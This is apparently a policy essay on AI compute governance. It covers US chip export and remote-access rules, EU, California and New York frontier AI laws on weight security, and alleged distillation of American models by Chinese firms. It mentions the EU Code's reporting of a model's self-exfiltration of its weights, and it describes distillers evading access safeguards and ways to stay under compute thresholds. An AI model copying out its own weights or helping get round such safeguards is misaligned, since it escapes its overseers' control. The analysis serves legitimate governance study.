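Selling chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had required a license since November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a part of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security later decided not to enforce. Exporters then asked whether the requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Data centers could keep using the chips they already had.

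A spokesperson told Quartz that the bureau was only clarifying an existing requirement (Tolomia, 2026). But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 decision had created a loophole, and it was unclear how many chips had been sold through it in a year. If the bureau is right, any of those sales made without a license were illegal. Either way, the episode suggests that confusion about the rules can make a chip control fail even without smuggling.

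The guidance dealt with chips that Chinese companies bought, but rented chips work about as well for training a model. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how these companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, including parts of Southeast Asia.

The rule in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from the listed countries more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the total for all the chips involved). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever its staff work.

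Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, explains how the bureau tries to prevent evasion. The bureau counts several data centers as one if they're linked to share resources and balance workloads. A new use of old chips can also require a license. For example, if a data center in Malaysia starts renting to a Chinese customer above the threshold, its operator needs a license even if it bought the chips years ago and somebody else imported them. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

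Chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centers who their customers are. If a data center can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The license requirement doesn't apply to computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centers that American companies run.

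The same rule requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to prohibited users. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies the government has already approved. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement for chips and category 4E091.

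### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with the other estimates if each of those chips has a little more than twice the TPP of an H100.

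With the same round numbers as before, the 760 chips perform

760 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, these chips deliver about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the old 10²⁶ threshold and a two-hundredth of the example run. The full run would take them about 52 years. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would cut that to about 26 years, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The chip's TPP stays the same, since TPP is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

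A cluster of this size is too small to secretly train a frontier model, but its 760 chips could run 23 copies of the two-terabyte model from the earlier example, enough for about 1,800 AI agents working around the clock. They could also fine-tune models or test new training methods. A Chinese company might rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centers and use them for separate jobs. Spreading one training run across them would presumably make them "linked", since they would share a workload.

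The limit is much stricter than anything the Diffusion Rule applied to the middle group of countries. According to WilmerHale, the old rule's exception for small orders let companies export more than twice as much without a license. But companies from the listed countries could never use that exception, so the comparison mainly shows how many more data centers now have to monitor their customers. The government can also license exports above the limit.

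Failures of the controls will be hard to see from outside. A data center could rent computing power to a company in Singapore that looks independent but works for a Chinese developer. The rule extends to customers that train models for companies from the listed countries or provide models to them, according to Holland & Knight, but someone still has to discover who the customer works for. A strong new Chinese model wouldn't prove that the controls had failed, because its developer might have used Chinese chips, better algorithms or distillation.

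### A limit on rivals

The November rule is compute governance but not a pause, because it doesn't require anyone to stop training. Under the export rules, an American company can start a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one a hundred times as large, without informing the government. A Chinese company can do the same if it has enough chips of its own.

The rule's supporters want it to help American companies stay ahead. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race." BIS likewise lists continued American leadership in technology among its goals. The rule does very little for someone who wants a pause because the next model may be dangerous. If the danger comes from the model itself, having an American company train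 it doesn't reduce the danger, and a bigger lead may encourage that company to keep training. Chip controls might slow the closest competitors enough for the leader to spend more time on safety, but the rule doesn't require it to.

The Diffusion Rule was slightly closer to a pause. The bureau hoped that keeping the newest weights and the largest clusters in a few places would give people time to understand each generation of models before it spread. The rule would have delayed the spread of frontier models around the world, but not their development.

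### Did dropping the weights control leave a gap?

The repeal of 4E091 changed nothing in practice because the bureau had never enforced it. The category also offered little protection against theft, since thieves would ignore a license requirement. Developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons not to give their weights to foreigners. If the control had gone into effect, it would mostly have affected companies that wanted to store their own weights abroad.

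But the repeal seems to have left a real, though narrow, security gap at those companies, and that is the reason to regret it. Suppose an American developer builds a data center in Malaysia. It can import the chips without a license if its supplier files the reports, and it can then copy its newest model there to serve customers in Asia. The Diffusion Rule would have made it meet the security requirements for storing weights. The November rule has no such requirements, so the developer decides how well to guard the copy, even though the same rule singles out Malaysia for its high risk of diversion.

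The remote access rule fills part of the gap. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that a license is needed when a customer uses rented computing above the threshold to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. The rule applies to chips in foreign data centers. It doesn't seem to cover a developer that trains a model on chips in Texas and sends the weights to a company in China, although sanctions or the older bans on supporting foreign militaries might. No large American developer is likely to do this openly with its best closed model. The government could guard against it by restoring the export control on weights, but a law on how developers must protect their weights everywhere would also cover the copies in the United States, where most of them are.

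There is a reasonable case for leaving weights out of export law. The 10²⁶ threshold would soon have become outdated as algorithms and open-weight models improved, and the bureau has decades of experience with physical goods such as chips. The case is weaker for someone who thinks a frontier model could help build weapons. On that view, one leaked copy is more dangerous than 760 rented chips, but the November rule focuses on chips.

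### Legal doubts and pending bills

The strongest objection to the November rule is that the bureau may lack the authority for parts of it. The bureau used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because they shipped nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. It has now acted without such a law. The bureau can reply that it regulates the chips and what people do with them after export, which export law has long allowed. A court may have to decide whether that authority covers a data center in Singapore that never moves a chip.

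The bureau also announced that an older rule had always covered some of these arrangements, such as when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It told violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to complain, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

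Critics also object to the burden on companies. Suppliers and data centers now have to investigate their customers' owners and sometimes their customers' customers. The rule also tightens the conditions under which factories may make and package advanced chips, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that don't already have approval. VOA reported that China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and threatened countermeasures. Whether or not the ban on selling chips to Chinese companies is good policy, supporters of the rule are clearly right that the ban achieves little if those companies can rent the same chips across the border.

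Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House did so in January 2026, but the bill had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. Three other bills would change the chip controls. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt US export limits on chipmaking machines. None of these bills would cap the size of an American training run. Any that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

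## Frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York: compute decides who must protect weights

Laws in the European Union, California and New York address how developers protect model weights, at least for the largest models. US export rules never did this for weights kept in the US. All three jurisdictions use a compute threshold to decide which developers have duties. A developer above the threshold must assess risks, plan its security and report serious incidents, but it can still train a model of any size.

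### Who is above the threshold

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

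A developer can contest the presumption by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog's summary of the official guidance. The Commission then decides whether the evidence is good enough, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explains. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

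California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. US export law used the same figure for weights until November 2026. Neither state has a procedure for contesting the threshold or for adding a smaller model. A developer that passes the threshold has to plan its weight security only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

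The revenue test could leave out a well-funded start-up. At the chip speeds in the earlier examples, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company with enough investment but little revenue could pay that without having to tell either state how it protects the resulting model.

All three laws count compute beyond pretraining. The EU includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, points out. California and New York include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to a model.

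### The duties on weights

In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU AI Act, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 adds that this should cover "the entire model lifecycle" where appropriate, so a half-trained model needs protection too. Neither passage defines "adequate". The details are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

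California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same clause but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

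Neither state sets a minimum level of security, whether on RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale or any other. A company writes its own plan, so it could probably comply with a modest one. Publication gives the plan some force, because a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But developers may redact passages to protect their cybersecurity, and they have the best reason to do so in a security plan.

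The laws differ most in what a developer must report after a theft. In California and New York, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft. Under the EU Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of becoming aware of it (full text in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial edition). The prefix "self-" extends the duty to cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

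| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must plan weight security | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Report a theft that injures nobody? | Yes, under the Code | No | No |
| Usual deadline for a report | 5 days for lost weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
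| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### One developer under the EU rules

Imagine a developer in Lisbon that owns 20,000 H100s and wants to sell its next model in Europe. The model will have 400 billion weights, and the company will train it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so pretraining needs

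6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company can check this figure against its hardware. Each chip runs at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a 52-day run uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating synthetic data and fine-tuning add 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total of 4 × 10²⁵ is four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

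Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. In this case the company knows as soon as it settles on the plan, so it may have to notify the Commission before it switches on the chips. The training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day and continues unchanged.

The company then signs the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects those developers to test and secure their models. The company's security plan starts with a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, which are roughly the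 attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. The Code lets the company decide, based on how capable its model is, whether to expect attacks from hostile governments too.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the main categories of protective measures: general security, protection of unreleased weights, stronger protection for the interfaces that give access to them, insider threats, and checks that all of this works. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that developers should run background checks on anyone who can read or change unreleased weights. They should also isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out, and look for signs that someone has tampered with the training data. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same ends, and can phase measures in as the model becomes more capable.

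Before releasing the model, the company gives the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release. The report also covers the company's security measures, including how closely they match outside guidance such as RAND's study on securing model weights.

Five months later, the company finds that a contractor has copied the weights to a private server. It has five days to send the AI Office a first report on when and how this happened, what harm followed and what the company is doing about it. The wording refers to breaches in which the model itself was involved, which doesn't quite describe an ordinary theft, but it also mentions stolen weights, which suggests that the duty covers this case. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, although nobody can prove that no other copy of the weights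 exists.

The company may have been training a larger model throughout this sequence. No step automatically requires it to stop, but one commitment in the Code can lead to a halt. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including theft, acceptable. Otherwise they must add protections and reassess the risks before proceeding. A company whose security had fallen far behind its model could therefore have to stop work until its security caught up. Letting the company write the criteria and apply them to itself weakens this promise, though the company must justify its judgment to the AI Office.

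The Code also exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than some open-weight model. The abandoned US control on weights made a similar exception. If a competitor published the weights of a more capable model, the company in Lisbon could drop the Code's security measures for its own model. It would still have the general duty in the Act, because following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

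### Why withdrawing a model isn't a pause

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A withdrawal affects only one model's availability in the EU. The developer can still offer that model elsewhere and use the same chips to train a larger one. A pause would stop a training run before the model was finished. The Commission's power should help against criminals misusing a model in Europe, but it does much less to prevent theft, because a withdrawn model's weights remain on the developer's servers. A recall also cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

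Whether the Act covers a model also depends on whether it is on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this exclusion by treating some internal use as a market release, such as when a company relies on a model to provide a service to others. A developer that keeps a powerful model purely for research may still fall outside the rules, even though the model's weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

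California and New York gave their officials no power to withdraw a model. New York came closer with the original RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025 and which would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the US law firm DWT. Amendments that she signed in March 2026 removed the ban on risky releases and brought the act close to California's law.

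New York also bars large frontier developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the oversight costs. This differs from a license to train because the state doesn't decide whether training may begin. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and doesn't cover the model's safety. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, in addition to its unpaid share. By comparison, the 128-megawatt cluster in the earlier example would use about $150,000 worth of electricity a day at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

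### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and that month it issued binding requests about security practices. Developers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. The requests do not themselves order better security or a halt to training, but they are important because being able to demand answers helps the regulator notice a weak security plan before someone steals the weights.

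California's duties began in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders can't easily tell how well they are working, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official summary is due on January 1, 2027, and will give only anonymous totals. Even a complete set of reports would omit thefts that hadn't yet injured anyone.

New York's law takes effect on the same day, so no developer has had to comply with it yet. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and publish its first summary a year later. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million.

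When Hochul signed the original bill, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto safety rules for the country while Congress struggled to agree on any. But DWT considers both states' laws prime targets for a federal challenge under President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

### When the same capability takes less compute

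Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. What takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will then take

10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

two years later. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from $14 million to about $1.5 million. The estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is slightly slower, with better algorithms worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate the same capability would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

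At the faster of these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the American threshold, would take less than the EU's threshold in a little over two years. At the slower rate, that would happen in two and a half years. The later model would need less compute but be as useful to a thief as the earlier one. California and New York would place no special duty on its developer to protect the weights, and the EU would do so only if the Commission designated the model.

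The fixed European threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, because leading developers keep using more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore calls it problematic and reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what worries them. If they are worried about the unknown abilities of the newest models, they should raise it as the frontier advances. To keep covering a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, they would have to lower it by two-thirds every year, and it would soon cover many harmless projects.

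### Compute that nobody counts

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute for each answer, letting it reason at greater length or choose the best of many attempts. The three thresholds exclude this inference compute unless it forms part of training. The EU's total, for example, includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens. This takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens costs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the developer lets the model make 100 attempts at each of 100 million questions, it spends

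4 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 100 million = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

four times the threshold, and stays below it.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses much more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and extra inference will not replace training equally well for every task. The paper also draws on Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. Hooker goes further and argues that the link between training compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on.

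Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures. A company that understated a training run's compute by a third might go unnoticed unless its electricity bills or cloud records revealed the discrepancy.

### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends that lawmakers be able to update it. The main advantage of a threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while nobody can test a model until some version of it exists. This early notice is particularly useful for weight security, because a company needs its defenses in place while it is training the model.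 A high threshold also spares small companies and university researchers the cost of extensive testing.

This is a good defense of a threshold that triggers further checks. Ansari reports that researchers sympathetic to thresholds want them combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. The EU's system comes closest to this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and signatories to the Code must sort risks into levels based on what their models can do. Although inference compute doesn't help bring a model under the rules, signatories must also update their report to the AI Office if more of it materially changes a model's capabilities.

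The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but it contains no formula or timetable. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's new office can also recommend changes and can require developers to publish or report more.

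California and New York are less prepared than the EU for a dangerous model that needs little compute. Large developers in these states must assess the capabilities of their frontier models, but no official can extend the duties to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that addressing that risk might require another law.

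## Distillation and open release: capability that spreads without theft

Frontier AI laws require developers to protect model weights from theft. This protection does little to stop other companies from getting much of a model's capability by training on its answers, or to stop anyone from getting all of it if the developer publishes the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a capable model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. This training adjusts the student's own weights, without anyone reading or copying the teacher's. Most distillation is routine. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security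 (CNAS), a Washington research organization. The dispute is about developers who distill someone else's model without permission.

CNAS describes four uses for a teacher model. It can write new training examples, spell out its reasoning for the student model to imitate, clean up data from other sources, or grade the student's attempts at hard problems. Grading matters because some work, such as translating a large piece of software into another programming language, takes a very capable model to judge.

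Weight security can't prevent any of this, because distillers use the answers that the developer sells. The narrow interface that RAND recommends at SL3 lets customers send text and get text back, which is all a distiller needs. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose estimate CNAS cites, estimated that those exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, compared with two terabytes for the weights file in the earlier example. A limit loose enough for ordinary customers would have let all of that text through.

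### The 2026 allegations

Anthropic's February disclosure named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and said they had worked through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers. An exchange is one request and the answer to it:

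| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

These add up to about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving counts. It said SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a distiller may not have to send the questions itself.

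Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the companies got access through resellers that used false identities and sometimes stolen payment cards or access keys, so there was some theft, though not of weights. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and saved exchanges for training.

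In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The daily average rose from about 640,000 in that period to 1.6 million in the September figure. The published totals are consistent either with Alibaba speeding up or with Anthropic getting better at recognizing its traffic.

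OpenAI made similar claims in a February 2026 memo, in which it accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the online journal Just Security. VOA reported that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

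The US government has made the same accusation. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that foreign groups, mainly based in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to CNAS. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service.

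### What the accused companies answer

Moonshot denied part of this in July, when it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains of its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture, not from distillation. It declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the charge against K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. They spoke in July, before Anthropic published its count for Moonshot.

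Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, who defends distillation as common throughout the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic has its own interests too, since it competes with these companies and has long favored chip restrictions against China. Music publishers are also suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a license, which it defends as fair use. The publishers' lawsuit and Anthropic's complaint both concern whether a developer may train on somebody else's text without permission. If Anthropic is right about who ran the fake accounts, the distillers' position is harder to defend.

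Outsiders can't check that, because the evidence is in account records that only Anthropic and perhaps the government have seen. Large-scale copying probably took place, because several American companies describe it and the accused have mostly declined to answer in detail. It is far less clear how much the copying helped, since Anthropic counted the answers a company collected, not how many it trained on.

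According to CNAS, nobody has measured the benefit because an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, which could mean that those skills are the easiest to distill or that the developers worked hardest on them. CNAS infers that distillation helps because companies in such a competitive market would otherwise be making a remarkable mistake by putting so much effort into it. It also compares token volumes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples, and even Lambert's lower figure is 23 times that. This is decent evidence that distillation helps, but it falls well short of supporting the agencies' claim that distillation is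 the core of Chinese strategy.

### Blocked answers and blocked chips

In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that two different obstacles were delaying two Chinese developers. The Business Times ran the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One person attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's main problem was chips. It rents the compute for its training runs, mostly overseas, and expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026,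 so on the old schedule K4 would follow in about January 2027, but the estimate is now the middle of that year.

Kyle Chan's distinction between post-training and pretraining, mentioned in the first section, helps explain the difference. A developer soon notices when it loses access to a teacher model's answers, but it sees the full effect of losing compute only when its next flagship model is due.

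The Lisbon developer's model shows the size of the gap. It had 400 billion weights, and pretraining on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s, roughly the new limit, would need almost four years for that run. Training the finished model on 200 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes only

6 × 400 billion × 200 billion = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about 18.5 days on the same chips. Reinforcement learning would add to this, since the student has to make many attempts at each problem. Even so, a limit that rules out pretraining does little to stop a company from absorbing answers it already has.

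Distillation also moves work onto American chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 chips running the two-terabyte model would need about 50 days to write 200 billion tokens. A distiller leaves that computation to the teacher's owner. CNAS lists this as one reason distillation matters to companies short of compute, but it also recommends keeping and strengthening chip controls, because they limit how much a company can do with the teacher's answers.

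Z.AI's releases fit Chan's distinction less well than Moonshot's do. The delayed model is the flagship, with roughly 3 trillion weights, while the smaller GLM-5.4 came out that same week. A flagship also needs post-training, and CNAS notes that distilled text can also be used in pretraining. Both obstacles can therefore delay the same model, and one anonymous source is not enough to separate their effects.

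A single careless developer can undo much of what the others do to prevent distillation, because companies can switch to models that are easier to copy. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a person cited by The Business Times. Anthropic says Z.AI similarly gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American one with weaker safeguards.

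New compute is harder to find. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. That sum would buy slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, where the same US limit applies, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could leave China less exposed to such rules later.

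### The price of guarding answers

The safeguards that slowed Z.AI control who may ask a model questions and how much of its reasoning the answers reveal, so they fall outside all three policies. Anthropic bans suspicious accounts, blocks requests that look like distillation, asks some customers to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning in place of the original. Each of these measures also affects honest customers. For example, someone who wants to check how the model reached an answer now gets only the summary.

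Better detection would require companies to share what they see. A distiller can spread its questions over several cloud services, so each provider sees only a fragment. But cloud companies promise to keep customers' conversations private, even from the developer of the model. CNAS proposes that they share account patterns and coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, but not the text. It also wants the president to be able to bar American companies from selling AI services to named foreign developers. In June 2026, when CNAS made these proposals, US export rules didn't treat a model's answers as controlled items.

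Security is one reason to accept some of these drawbacks, because a student model can learn a skill from its teacher without learning when to refuse. Anthropic says its experiments found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If independent researchers confirm this, filtering out dangerous questions won't be enough, because much of the risk would come from general reasoning.

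### When the developer publishes the weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all offer open-weight models. If one of them distills an American model and publishes the result, anyone can download a model with the copied capabilities. Other developers can then distill the published model on their own machines, without an account that a provider could ban.

Adapting a published model costs very little compared with training one. Suppose the Lisbon developer publishes its model, and a small company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of specialist text. The two jobs compare as follows, at $2 per chip-hour:

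| | Training from scratch | Adapting the published model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 100 million |
| FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Chip-hours | 25 million | 170 |
| Cost of compute | $50 million | $330 |

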